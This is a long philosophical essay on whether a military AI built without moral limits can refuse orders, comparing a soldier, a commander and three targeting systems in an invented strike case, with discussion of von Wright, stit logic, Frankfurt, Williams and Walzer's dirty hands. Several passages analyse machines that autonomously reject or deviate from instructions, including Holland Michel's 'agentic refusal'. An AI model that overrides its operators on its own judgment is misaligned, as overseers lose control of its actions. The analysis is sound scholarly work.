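# Can a military AI built without moral limits refuse, and how does it differ from an agent that overrides them?

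## The question and the terms it needs

Military AI is a loose term for software that armed forces use to fight or to prepare for fighting. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, and its *Frequently asked questions* on the subject cover autonomous weapons, decision-support systems, cyber operations, logistics, surveillance and intelligence analysis. Some of this software now does work in which soldiers have always had to make moral choices. A soldier who gets a bad order can refuse it, or can see that it is bad and carry it out anyway, which is a familiar kind of wrongdoing. Software may fit neither description, because its designers may have given it no standard by which an order could count as bad. Can such a system refuse at all? Is it better or worse than a person who knows a moral limit and breaks it, or are the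 two not comparable?

### One order, five agents

An invented case lets us compare the two agents in the same situation. An enemy supply officer is spending the night in a house in a small town. About forty civilians are asleep in the same house, most of them from three families who fled the front. Headquarters knows this and orders a strike on the house anyway. Killing the officer would hurt the enemy only a little, because somebody else would be doing his job within a week. In the morning he will drive off alone along an empty road, where a strike would not endanger the civilians.

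The order can reach any of five agents.

- A soldier reads it, answers that she will not kill forty people to get at one supply officer, and does not fire.
- A commander reads it and sees what the soldier sees. He thinks the strike is wrong. He orders it all the same, because headquarters is insisting and he does not want to be the man who let the officer go.
- A rule-bound system contains a rule that its engineers wrote in: no strike if the estimate of civilian deaths is above ten.
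- A stripped system is the same machine after a technician, acting on instructions, has deleted the rule.
- A system built without limits never had that rule or anything else that would do its work. It matches the officer to the house, selects a munition and releases it.

The rule-bound system stops when the estimate is correct. But if a clerk types 4 where the surveillance report had 40, the estimate drops below ten, the rule doesn't block the strike, and the bomb falls. Every agent except the soldier can therefore carry out the same strike and kill the same people, and an investigator who had only the rubble to examine could not tell the four apart.

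If the strike is the same, what, if anything, makes the commander, the rule-bound system, the stripped system and the system built without limits morally different from one another? And which of the five, counting the soldier, refuses in any meaningful sense? The soldier clearly does. When the clerk types correctly, the rule-bound system also declines an order that it could carry out. This can be called functional refusal, meaning that a rule or higher goal in the system blocks the order. Moral refusal is declining because the agent itself takes the act to be wrong. A blocked strike may or may not meet the conditions for moral refusal.

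On the night of the strike, the stripped system and the system built without limits may run identical code and differ only in their history. Anyone who thinks this difference matters morally has to explain why a deleted line still matters, or else say that what counts is the technician who deleted it. The commander is like the stripped system in that each had a limit and went ahead, but he set his own limit aside, while the system had no part in losing its rule.

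This case is clearer than most real ones. If the officer were more important, or the count of people in the house less certain, the soldier and the commander might honestly disagree about whether the strike was wrong. The commander would then be making a judgement, possibly a mistaken one. The example includes the target's low value and the empty road to rule that out, so the commander knows the strike is wrong.

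### Moral limits, moral categories and moral agents

A moral limit is a consideration that rules an act out for an agent even when the act is ordered or useful. The soldier would not have such a limit if she saw forty deaths as a strong reason to refuse, but one that a sufficiently angry general could outweigh. To override a moral limit is to recognise it and decide to act against it, as the commander does.

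Many rules are not moral limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* notes that even small societies without writing sometimes distinguish morality from etiquette, law and religion. An army regulation may forbid, or a safety catch prevent, exactly what morality forbids without being a moral limit. Much of the dispute is about whether the engineers' rule about ten deaths is a moral limit for the system or only for the engineers.

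To run into a moral limit, an agent needs moral categories, the concepts (wrong, cruel, innocent, owed) that let it see an act as ruled out. Having these concepts takes more than having the information needed to sort people. *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (Leveringhaus, 2022) explains that, in the standard theory of just war, non-combatants have a moral claim against soldiers not to be killed intentionally, while combatants have no such claim during the fighting. A machine could correctly mark forty people as civilians in a database without grasping that claim.

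This also separates amoral from immoral. An immoral agent, like the commander, acts against limits that it recognises. An amoral agent either lacks moral categories or has them and is unmoved by them, so "amoral" is not a milder form of "immoral". The philosopher Herbert Fingarette made this point in a 1967 essay about the psychopath, someone with no moral concern for others and no sensitivity to reproach. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility*, Fingarette came to think it was a mistake to call such a person irresponsible or evil, as most people do at first. He argued that it makes sense to judge people responsible or irresponsible only if holding them responsible might make them act better, and with the psychopath there is no prospect of that. On this view, the psychopath is not a moral agent. The encyclopedia warns that denying people that standing takes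 a great deal away from them, because it means we stop treating their actions as their own.

A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and that others can fairly praise or blame. Ordinary adults are the standard example, but philosophers disagree about what makes them moral agents. Followers of Immanuel Kant say it is the capacity to deliberate among reasons and act on principle, while followers of David Hume give priority to feelings, particularly sympathy, shame and guilt. The dispute makes little practical difference for people, since most adults have both, but it could determine whether a machine counts as a moral agent. A system that deliberated well but felt nothing would be a promising candidate to a Kantian and a hopeless one to a Humean. Moral agency may also come in degrees, as it seems to in children.

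"Moral agent" also has a weaker sense. The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed in 2004 that artificial agents count as moral agents in roughly the way a search-and-rescue dog might. The dog is the source of a good or bad act, and people can correct it, but nobody holds it morally responsible. The equivalent correction for a badly behaved program would be deleting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012, revised 2023) reports this proposal and the objection that it draws attention away from the people who build and deploy the machines. It also reports that most philosophers would not call current computers moral agents if that meant holding them morally responsible. This strict sense is the one that matters for the five agents, because the commander, unlike a falling roof, can be blamed.

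### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

"Responsible" can mean at least three things when applied to the deaths in the house. One is causal responsibility. A faulty gasket can be responsible in this sense for a car breaking down, though nobody blames the gasket. In any version of the case, many things are causally responsible for the deaths, including the bomb, the software, the clerk's typing and the order.

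Being morally responsible for an outcome means being open to praise or blame for it, and causing the outcome is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a man who flips a switch and sets off an explosion he had no reason to expect. He caused the explosion, but he may not be to blame for it. Young children also cause harm for which it would be wrong to hold them responsible. According to the encyclopedia's entry on computing, most accounts set three conditions: the person's action must be connected to the outcome, the person must know and be able to consider the possible consequences, and the person must be free to act otherwise. The commander easily meets all three. The technician who deleted the rule meets the first, but may never have heard of the house. The designers of the system built without limits are even further removed. The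 systems themselves are also causes, but whether they can be responsible depends on whether they are moral agents. If they are not, and the people involved all have good excuses, there may be nobody to blame, a worry philosophers call the responsibility gap.

Legal responsibility is what the law assigns, and it often follows moral responsibility, but not exactly. Courts punish murder more heavily than attempted murder, even when both attackers had the same intent and one missed. Under strict liability, a person can be liable for a harm she could not have prevented. A tyrant's law may require people to hurt the innocent. So a finding about whether the strike was lawful would not show who, if anyone, deserves blame for it.

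### Weapons, target recommenders and language models

The three systems in the case could be any of several real kinds of machine, and the kind affects how directly the software's output leads to the strike.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), its sensors pick up heat, shape, movement or a radar signal, and it strikes when the readings match a general profile of the target. The user therefore cannot know in advance exactly who or what the weapon will hit, or when. None of this requires AI, and a landmine fits the description. "Autonomous" here means only that no operator is involved at the moment of attack, whereas in moral philosophy it describes a person who acts on thoughts and motives that are authentically her own. Militaries mostly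 use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and with a human supervisor who can step in, though the ICRC sees those restraints loosening.

A target recommender stops one step earlier than an autonomous weapon. It filters intelligence, flags people or buildings and may propose an attack, and then a human decides. According to Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, the weapon executes a targeting decision, while the recommender supports a person making one. The weapon's tasks are also narrower, limited to carrying out the attack, whereas a recommender can help to draw up target lists beforehand and assess the damage afterwards. One of their examples, which is close to the invented case, is "Where's Daddy?", an Israeli system that reportedly uses mobile-phone data to alert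 its operators when a target they have already chosen is at a given location. If such a system mistakes a civilian for a fighter, harm follows only if a person believes the output and acts on it. This gives some protection, but it is unclear how much, because people tend to trust automated output over their own judgement and can end up approving whatever appears on the screen. A single machine can also operate as either kind. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage the target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages it by itself.

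Language models, which produce text in reply to text, are newer to the military, and most of their work there is office work. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for such models, had 1.5 million users in June 2026, according to Hale (2026) in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*. By September the department was giving some 3 million military and civilian staff access to ChatGPT and Grok, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to*. Later that month, the platform had more than 2 million users in one week, as Graham (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

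The same kind of AI model can be used to draft a report to Congress or to bomb a house. In Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026, US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude, through a targeting platform called Maven, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) gives that figure and contrasts generative models with the narrow systems that the Pentagon has fielded for years, which do one task and stay fixed. A narrow system that recognises tanks by their shape has no obvious place for a moral category such as cruelty. A language model has learned from an enormous quantity of human writing, in which people often use words like "cruel" and "innocent", so it is much less obvious how a designer would build one without moral categories.

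### Distinction and proportionality

Two rules of war apply to the house. The first, distinction, requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objects. A house is normally a civilian object. The enemy's use of it can make it a military objective, but only while that use lasts and only if destroying it offers a definite military advantage. The supply officer is a combatant, and he remains a lawful target even when asleep, unless he surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight. Headquarters can therefore say, with some justification, that it is attacking him and not the families. Just war theory allows for this defence by separating deaths that an attacker intends from deaths that an attacker merely foresees.

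Proportionality limits how far the defence goes. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, in their study of the customary rules of war, describe it as prohibiting an attack that may be expected to cause incidental civilian harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule binds in civil wars as well as wars between states. It depends on what the attacker could expect at the time, not on what happened. Because the rule sets no number, the engineers' threshold of ten is a crude substitute. It would allow nine deaths for a trivial gain and block eleven for a very large one. Applying the rule requires weighing harm against advantage to find the limit, but once the expected harm is excessive, the attack is prohibited even if headquarters orders it.

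According to the ICRC, civilian deaths beside a lawful target can be lawful only if the attacker took all feasible precautions to avoid or reduce them and did not expect them to be excessive. The strike on the house fails both conditions, because headquarters could have waited to strike the man on the empty road, and forty deaths are excessive for killing someone the enemy will replace in a week.

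In a 2025 submission to the United Nations on military AI, the ICRC wrote that the humans using a system, not the system itself, must comply with the law. If the stripped system or the system built without limits destroys the house, the lawbreakers are whoever ordered the strike and whoever switched the machine on knowing about the families. Blame is harder to assign if the rule-bound system destroys it, because an operator who saw only the clerk's figure, and had good reason to trust it, expected four deaths, not forty.

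## What it takes to refuse an order

When the clerk types the right number, the house survives the night under two of the five agents, the soldier and the rule-bound system. It would also survive if somebody had left the radio off, but that wouldn't be a refusal. Refusing an order evidently takes more than not carrying it out, and what more it takes is harder to define than it looks.

### Five conditions

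To refuse an order, an agent must receive it, and receive it as an order. If a soldier's radio is off when she is ordered to strike a house, she doesn't fire, but she hasn't refused. Nor has she refused if she reads the same words in a training manual or hears them in a language she doesn't speak. This matters more for machines than for people. A language model translating a captured message that contains the words "strike the house" processes every word of the order, but it isn't refusing to strike when it simply goes on translating.

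The agent must also be able to comply. A soldier with no aircraft and no bomb can only report that fact. A language model's reply that it has no map of the town is also a report of inability, and anyone testing such models has to count it separately from a refusal. The agent must also not comply or try to. A soldier who presses the bomb release has not refused, even if the mechanism jams and the house is spared.

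Finally, the agent must hold back for a reason. If the soldier falls asleep before carrying out the order, or mistypes the coordinates and hits an empty field, the house survives only by accident, and she hasn't refused. The reason can be a bad one, so a soldier who doesn't fire because she would rather stay in bed has still refused.

The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright reached nearly the same list in *Norms and Existence*, a chapter of his 1963 book *Norm and Action*. For him, a person disobeys if he understands the order and can do the kind of thing it demands, but doesn't even try. In his example, an officer orders a soldier to swim across a river, and the soldier stays on the bank and says he can't swim that far. If he is lying, a court martial can punish him for disobedience. If he is telling the truth, the army might still punish him for his manner, or for never having learned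 to swim, but not for disobeying, because "there is 'room' for disobedience only where obedience is possible". Von Wright concedes that the border between disobeying and trying unsuccessfully isn't sharp in the individual case.

He doesn't list the reason as a separate condition. For people he hardly needs to, since someone who understands an order, could carry it out and doesn't try will nearly always have a reason. But a program can receive a valid command, parse it correctly, have a working release mechanism, and still do nothing because of a bug in an unrelated part of the code. Without the fifth condition, that failure would count as disobedience.

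### Forbearance, and seeing to it that

Von Wright explains disobedience in terms of a simpler notion, forbearance, which he defines in an earlier chapter, *Act and Ability*. An agent forbears to do a thing on some occasion exactly when he "can do this thing but does in fact not do it". A person doesn't forbear to close a window that is already closed, or to change the weather, because he can't do either.

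Von Wright distinguishes four grades of forbearance. In the weakest, the agent can do something but does not do it, and he need not have noticed the opportunity. In the second he knows that he could do it, in the third he also decides not to, and in the fourth he is tempted as well, which people call abstaining. Refusal requires at least the third grade. Von Wright also counts an agent who tries and fails to do something within his ability as having forborne to do it, so doing and forbearing together cover every case in which the agent can do the thing. By this rule, a soldier who tries to bomb a house but fails because the bomb release jams has forborne to bomb it. Forbearance is therefore too broad to define refusal, although every successful refusal of a feasible order involves it.

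Logicians later turned the idea into a formula. Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff proposed in 1988 that sentences about action should be put in the form [a stit: A], where "stit" abbreviates "sees to it that", a is an agent and A is any sentence. Belnap (1991), in *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency*, restates the proposal and writes refraining as

[a stit: not [a stit: A]]

An agent refrains from seeing to it that A when she sees to it that she does not see to it that A. Simply not seeing to it that A is too weak a condition. For example, nobody saw to it that the moon hung high last night, but that doesn't mean anyone refrained from doing so.

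To work out when the formula is true, picture a moment from which the world could go on in several ways, called histories. The agent's options at that moment sort the histories into groups. By taking an option she settles which group the future belongs to, and chance or other people settle the rest. In the simplest version, known as deliberative stit and explained in Ruhr University Bochum's *Seeing to it that*, [a stit: A] is true on a history if it meets two requirements:

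- A is true on every history in the option that the agent takes there.
- A is false on at least one history that was open at that moment.

The first requirement means that her choice guarantees A, and the second that A was not going to happen anyway.

Let A be "the bomb leaves the rack", and give the agent two options, Release and Hold. Release contains two histories: h1, on which the officer dies, and h2, on which he has just stepped outside and lives. Hold contains only h3. A is true on h1 and h2 and false on h3. Suppose the agent holds. Since A is false on h3, [a stit: A] is false there too, so "not [a stit: A]" is true on the only history in Hold. This meets the first requirement of the outer "sees to it". The second requirement is that the agent sees to it that A on some open history, so that "not [a stit: A]" is false there. She does so on h1, since Release guarantees A and A could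 have been false. The whole formula, [a stit: not [a stit: A]], is therefore true on h3, and the agent refrains.

If the agent has only one option, that option contains every open history. For [a stit: A] to be true, A must be true on every history in the option and false on at least one open history. These are the same histories, so no sentence A can meet both requirements. [a stit: A] is therefore false on every open history, and "not [a stit: A]" is true on all of them. The outer "sees to it" then fails, because it requires a history on which "not [a stit: A]" is false. So an agent with one option never refrains from anything, whether or not the bomb falls.

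An agent with one option never sees to anything either, so if the bomb falls, then in this logic the agent did not drop it. Belnap remarks that people are in this condition when asleep. The Bochum notes prove the general principle, which they call Aristotelian, that an agent is able to see to something exactly when it is able to refrain from it. They also state as a theorem that in deliberative stit the nested formula is equivalent to "does not see to it that A, but could". This is very close to von Wright's forbearance, except that "could" refers to this particular occasion, whereas von Wright's ability is a general one that an agent keeps even when something prevents the act.

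In his own version, Belnap traces an outcome back to the choices that led to it. One of his diagrams fits a gunner who agrees to work a night shift, during which an order to fire may or may not come. If it comes and he chooses not to fire, he has refused the order and so refrained from firing. If it never comes, he has not fired, but he has not refused or refrained either, although he left both possibilities open when he took the shift.

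The formula lets whoever draws the diagram decide how many options the agent has, a limitation that matters a good deal for machines. A thermostat drawn with two options would count as refraining from heating the room, though Belnap does not suggest drawing one that way. He mentions the "action" of programs and starter motors only as a wide, mechanical sense of the word, and thinks it arguable that what agents do is see to it that a program runs.

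It is therefore an open question which diagram fits the rule-bound system. Von Wright says that to hinder an agent is to make it unable, on one occasion, to do something it can generally do. If the rule is something the engineers did to the machine, they are hindering it at forty deaths, as a locked door hinders a prisoner. If the rule is part of the machine, the machine forbears. The code is the same in both cases, but anyone who says the machine refuses is assuming that the rule is part of it.

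### When "could comply" is put under pressure

The third condition, that the agent could comply, resembles a principle about blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) states it roughly as follows: a person is morally responsible for an act only if she could have acted differently. *Frankfurt-Style Cases and the Significance of the First Impression* retells a case that the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt devised in 1969 to refute this principle. A man named Black wants Jones to do something but would rather stay hidden, so he is ready to intervene only if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, and Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems just as responsible as if Black had not been there.

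In a similar case, the soldier reads the order and answers that she won't drop the bomb. She doesn't know that the release is stuck and that pressing it would have done nothing. Surely she refused the order, even though by the stit formula she did not refrain from dropping the bomb, because none of her options would have dropped it.

Von Wright imagines a man on the bank of a river that is too wide for him to swim. If the man isn't sure of this, he can try to cross, so by staying on the bank he forbears to try, which is different from forbearing to cross. Likewise, the soldier could have tried to comply and chose not to, and the stuck release plays no part in explaining why. The condition should therefore be that the agent could have tried to comply. That still excludes a man who knows he can't swim the river, because von Wright thinks nobody can try to do what he is convinced is impossible.

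Philosophers still argue about Frankfurt's case. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describes the "flicker of freedom" reply: Black needs some early sign that Jones is about to decide the other way, and Jones could have given that sign, so he had at least a thin alternative. In *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, Vihvelin (2000) agrees with Frankfurt that free will is compatible with determinism but thinks his stories shouldn't change anyone's mind. The soldier's refusal doesn't depend on how this dispute is resolved, because she had a substantial alternative, which was to press the release.

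A harder case is the soldier who can't bring herself to try. "I can't do this" is often a firmer refusal than "I won't", yet taken literally it means that the third condition fails. The standard example is Martin Luther's "Here I stand; I can do no other". *Volitional Necessity and Volitional Shift* discusses Frankfurt's use of this example and points out that neither logic nor any causal obstacle stopped Luther from backing down.

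Frankfurt calls this kind of impossibility volitional necessity. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously* (2005), he argues that a rational person cannot bring himself to do certain things that he has the power and skill to do. David Hume remarked that reason does not forbid a man to prefer the end of the world to a scratch on his finger. Frankfurt agrees that this preference contains no logical mistake, but says that anyone who had it would be crazy. He thinks something would also be wrong with a person who carefully weighed the world against the scratch and chose to save the world, because some options should not be weighed at all. On this view, a soldier who finds bombing the three families unthinkable is more rational than one who decides against it after weighing the reasons.

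The English philosopher Bernard Williams described something similar in *Moral incapacity*, an essay in his 1995 collection *Making Sense of Humanity*. He was interested in incapacities that express a person's moral life, which people have in mind when they say, usually as praise, that someone could not have done such a thing. Roman Altshuler, in a chapter of Perry and Herrera (2013), *The Moral Philosophy of Bernard Williams*, explains how Williams separated these from merely psychological incapacities, such as being unable to eat the brains of a living monkey. Someone with a psychological incapacity would fail if he tried, whereas someone with a moral incapacity will not try. A person also plans around a psychological incapacity as he would a broken leg, while a moral incapacity is typically a conclusion he reaches by thinking about what to do. A moral incapacity rules out only intentional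 acts, so a soldier who is morally incapable of killing the families could still kill them accidentally through a wrong coordinate.

Altshuler discusses a counterexample in which a revolutionary decides to shoot a man who has betrayed the group, but finds that he can't pull the trigger. All of his deliberation supported shooting. Williams answers that the revolutionary need not have actually reached "I can't" by deliberating, as long as his existing dispositions could have led him there that way. This seems a little strained. Frankfurt has less trouble with the case, because he traces the necessity to what a person can't help caring about, and allows that someone may judge an act to be required and still be unable to do it. *Knowledge of Moral Incapacity* instead traces the necessity to reason itself.

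A sceptic may suspect that "I can't" is only an emphatic "I won't". This is the first difficulty that Clark (1999) sets out to answer in *Moral incapacity and deliberation*. A definition of refusal does not need to settle the question, because in either case the soldier has the training, the aircraft and a working hand, and is stopped by her own will. The third condition can be adjusted once more to require that the agent have everything needed for an attempt except the willingness to make it.

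### The machine's "can't"

At forty deaths, the rule-bound system has a bomb, a working release mechanism and software that can guide the bomb to the house, but it doesn't attempt the strike. Williams held that a moral incapacity comes from the will but that the will can't simply remove it. The machine's block similarly comes from its decision procedure, which has no way of lifting it. So the machine's "can't" is much closer to Luther's than a jammed release's would be.

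The soldier and the machine differ in where the deliberation happened. The program takes the threshold as an input, compares 40 with 10, and stops before anything about the house or the people in it could count for or against. Williams accepts that a person's moral incapacity can also rule out an option in advance, but only because it rests on actual or possible deliberation by that same person. The machine's rule rests on deliberation by engineers in a meeting, and if they had left it out, nothing else in the machine would have led it to hold back. If someone asks the soldier why she can't do it, she can keep adding reasons, such as that the people are asleep, that they had nowhere else to go, and that the man will be alone on the road in the morning. The machine has nothing to add after the two numbers. A system that reached its "no" by weighing many things it had learned about people would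 narrow this gap, so the contrast holds for this machine but not necessarily for every machine.

Another worry is that a program could never have done otherwise. A deterministic program in the same state with the same input always produces the same output. Belnap's logic assumes that the future really forks, so a deterministic program has one option at every moment and never refrains. But if the whole physical world is deterministic, the soldier never refrains either, so determinism can't be what separates them. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* lists the two usual replies from people who think that free will and determinism are compatible: find a meaning of "could have done otherwise" that is consistent with determinism, or deny that free will requires the ability to do otherwise.

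Engineers can test whether a program meets the first sense by changing its input. The rule-bound system holds at 40 and releases at 4, so its holding depended on the count. A program that had crashed would hold at 4 as well. The system built without limits releases at 4, at 40 and at 400, so the families make no difference to what it does. In this sense the rule-bound system could have released the bomb, and there is a definite answer to what it would have done. This sense is useful for telling a block from a fault, but it is very easy to satisfy and doesn't by itself earn a system praise. A landmine that explodes under a truck and not under a hare also "could have done otherwise".

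Randomness does not give a model the ability to refuse an order. Language models commonly pick their words partly by chance, so the same order might produce a refusal on one run and a target list on the next. The model therefore has more than one possible future, but Belnap's diagrams distinguish forks that are choices for the agent from forks that are possibilities for nature, and a random-number generator creates only the second kind.

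### Two kinds of refusal, applied to the five agents

The rule-bound system's hold matches the researcher Arthur Holland Michel's definition of agentic refusal. In *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, he writes that it occurs when a computerised system "autonomously rejects or deviates from an instruction" to stay aligned with a higher goal. His examples include a chatbot that won't explain how to make mustard gas and a weapon that doesn't attack because many civilians are near the target. His larger worry is that a machine that refuses in this way takes away its user's chance to comply with the law deliberately. Agentic refusal is the same as functional refusal, provided that the system could have carried out the instruction. Another of his examples, a chatbot that declines to count to a million, is less clear, because a chatbot's replies have a maximum length and it may be unable to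 do the task.

Functional refusal needs the first four conditions and a minimal version of the fifth, in which the "reason" may be only a rule that blocks the instruction. A person can also refuse in this way, as when a clerk sends back a form because one box is empty. The clerk may have no view on whether the applicant deserves a permit. In moral refusal the reason has to be that the act is wrong, so a soldier who refuses an order because he would rather stay in bed is not refusing morally.

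Of the five agents, only the soldier clearly makes a moral refusal. The commander could have refused, so when he passes the order on, he is also refraining from refusing. When the clerk types 4, the rule-bound system neither refuses nor decides against refusing, because nothing in it registers that there is anything to refuse. Calling its hold at 40 a moral refusal would require showing that the machine itself takes the killing to be wrong, and a comparison of two numbers is poor evidence of that.

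The stripped system can't refuse this strike in either way. Von Wright would say the technician disabled it, since he removed its ability to refuse rather than blocking its use for one night. The system built without limits never had that ability, so nobody disabled it.

But "built without limits" means without moral limits, so a military AI of this kind can still refuse orders on other grounds, even often. Suppose its designers gave no thought to civilians but made it reject any order without a valid authorisation code. If headquarters sends the strike with last week's code, the system follows that rule and declines an instruction it could physically carry out, which is a functional refusal. It might also refuse to waste an expensive missile on a cheap truck. However, the forty people can't be its reason for refusing this strike.

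### Complying without obeying or consenting

With a valid code, the system built without limits bombs the house, but von Wright's account of commands makes it doubtful that the system obeyed. He says that someone who cannot do what an order demands neither obeys nor disobeys it. His chapter on ability adds that to compel an agent to do something is to prevent it from forbearing, and nobody can prevent what was never possible. The commander obeys headquarters, because he could have refused. A man whose finger somebody else forces down on the button is compelled. The system built without limits neither obeys nor is compelled, because it never had a capacity to refuse that someone could override.

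*The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) draws a related distinction between two principles about duties. The weaker one requires only that a duty could go unfulfilled, possibly through causes outside the agent. The stronger one requires that the agent be able to refrain from fulfilling it. A storm could stop the system from hitting the house, so its "duty" to strike would satisfy the weaker principle. It would fail the stronger one because the system can't refrain from carrying out a valid order. Anyone who accepts the stronger principle should say that headquarters operated the system without ever placing it under an obligation.

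Von Wright goes further and holds that a command exists only if the person giving it backs it with a threat of punishment that the recipient takes seriously. This is probably too strict, since it would mean that a volunteer who follows a leader he knows can't punish him isn't obeying anyone. But the threat of punishment does mark a difference between soldiers and the system. A soldier under orders has to weigh what will happen to her if she refuses, and a program that matches a target to a house and releases a munition does nothing comparable.

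The system does not consent to an order, for the same reason that it does not obey one. To consent is to accept an order when one could have withheld acceptance, and the system had no acceptance to withhold. If headquarters sends a questionable order to forty soldiers and none of them objects, that is weak evidence that the order is tolerable, because at least one of them might have spoken up. Forty copies of the system built without limits would all comply whether or not the order was decent, so headquarters would learn nothing about the order from their compliance.

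## How a person overrides a moral limit

Unlike the system built without limits, the commander saw that the strike was wrong and obeyed anyway. Philosophers have written a good deal about people who do this. Most of their examples are politicians and soldiers, but they also include Abraham preparing to sacrifice Isaac and Huckleberry Finn helping Jim escape slavery. They disagree about whether such a person can ever be right and what he owes afterwards.

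### The commander's half hour

Suppose the order reaches the commander at 2:00 a.m. and the bomb falls at 2:30. He reads the surveillance report and sees that the forty people rule the strike out, which is more than feeling uneasy or knowing that a military lawyer would object. He weighs this against the pressure from headquarters, decides to go ahead and orders the strike. For some minutes he can still call the aircraft back. After the bomb falls, he is left with a moral remainder, which is the guilt, regret or debt that stays with an agent who has overridden a real moral limit.

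Of these steps, only the recognition and the decision are essential. Without the recognition, he would be making a mistake or be an agent for whom the families never counted. Without the decision, he might have killed them by accident, or meant to refuse but lost his nerve when a general shouted at him. Losing his nerve would be weakness of will, which is not quite the same as overriding a limit. Almost any decision comes with a competing reason, but it can be a bad one, such as the thrill of breaking the limit.

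The commander can override a moral limit even if the act fails. If fog closes the airfield after he decides to kill the families, they live, but he has still made that decision. He may feel nothing afterwards, though he may still owe something. He must have been able to refuse when he decided, but he doesn't need to be able to turn back later. Launching a missile that nobody can recall would remove his later chances to stop the attack without changing what he had done.

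On 4 August 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, went through nearly all of this in one speech to parliament. He said that German troops had entered Belgium, that this broke international law, that Germany was acting from necessity, and that it would try to make amends once it had reached its military aims. He was candid about the breach but had no good reason for it. Marching through Belgium improved the odds of a quick victory over France, but Germany's survival did not depend on it.

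### Dirty hands and supreme emergency

Sometimes the competing reason is much better. In *Political Action*, the American political theorist Walzer (1973) imagines a politician who wins office by promising to end a colonial war. Rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings in the colony's capital, set to go off within twenty-four hours. His side has captured a rebel leader who probably knows where they are, and officials ask him to authorise torture. He does, although he believes torture is always wrong and said so angrily during his campaign. Walzer thinks this may be the right thing to do, but that the politician is still guilty of a moral crime. He calls this having dirty hands, after a play by Jean-Paul Sartre.

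Walzer argues that a politician can be right to order torture and still have something to answer for, because overriding the rule against torture doesn't cancel it. Utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences, can give a simpler account. They treat moral rules as summaries of earlier calculations that are useful in ordinary cases, so someone who has calculated carefully in a hard case can break a rule and be proud of it.

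Walzer replies that people don't talk this way when they defend themselves. Hamlet tells his mother, "I must be cruel only to be kind". The kindness is a justification, since it points to the good he expects to do. But "I must be cruel" is an excuse, and an excuse admits a fault. If the kindness had cancelled the cruelty, Hamlet would have had nothing to excuse. This is only evidence about how people speak, and a determined utilitarian can answer that they are confused. But the way they speak does describe what the politician thinks he is doing, and whether he is overriding a limit depends on what he recognises as a limit.

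The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* sets out two ways of avoiding the contradiction. Two parts of morality may conflict, such as the prisoner's rights and a leader's duty to protect the public. Or morality as a whole may sometimes be outweighed by something else, which people tend to call necessity. Either way, the outweighed moral considerations are still relevant to the decision. Some political realists deny this. E. H. Carr described realism as the view that no ethical standards apply to relations between states. A minister who sincerely believed this would not be overriding a moral limit when he betrayed an ally, and he would have no cause for remorse.

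Walzer's early examples also included an honest candidate who wins an important election by promising school-building contracts to a corrupt ward boss. Walzer later became much stricter. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he described a "supreme emergency" as a danger that is both close and unusually horrifying, as a Nazi victory was. He seems in the end to have thought that only such an emergency could justify dirty hands.

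On these grounds Walzer defended the British decision to bomb German cities early in the Second World War, when Britain had no other way of striking at Germany. British terror bombing killed some 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians, and Walzer thinks the great majority of the civilians died after the emergency had passed, when this defence no longer applied. On his account, even the early bombing overrode the right of the people in those cities not to be killed, and the goodness of the British cause did not diminish that right.

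The commander does not have dirty hands in Walzer's sense, because killing a supply officer whom the enemy will replace within a week averts no disaster. He has overridden a limit and done wrong, knowing that it was wrong. He might protest that he never aimed at the families and only foresaw their deaths. Neu, in *The supreme emergency of war*, criticises Walzer for reserving dirty hands for intentional killing, and argues that anyone with moral reasons to do something that will foreseeably kill innocent people has dirty hands too. If Neu is right, even a commander with a far more important target in the house would have done something wrong.

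### Abraham and Agamemnon

In the Bible, God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac, and Abraham raises the knife before God stops him. The Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard, in *Fear and Trembling* (1843), asks how anyone can honour Abraham for this instead of prosecuting him for murder. He answers that Abraham set aside the ethical, which Kierkegaard defines as what applies to everyone at every moment, for a goal, or *telos*, outside it. He calls this a teleological suspension of the ethical.

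Kierkegaard contrasts Abraham with Agamemnon, the Greek king who sacrifices his daughter so that the gods will let his fleet sail. Agamemnon puts his duty to a whole people above his duty to his daughter. He stays within the ethical, so everyone can understand him and weep for him. Abraham acts because God has asked for proof of his faith, not to save a people, and nothing he could say would make sense to his neighbours. Walzer's politician is much closer to Agamemnon, since he can tell the voters about the bombs in the apartment buildings. But Walzer considers the politician guilty, while Kierkegaard treats the tragic hero as a model of moral virtue.

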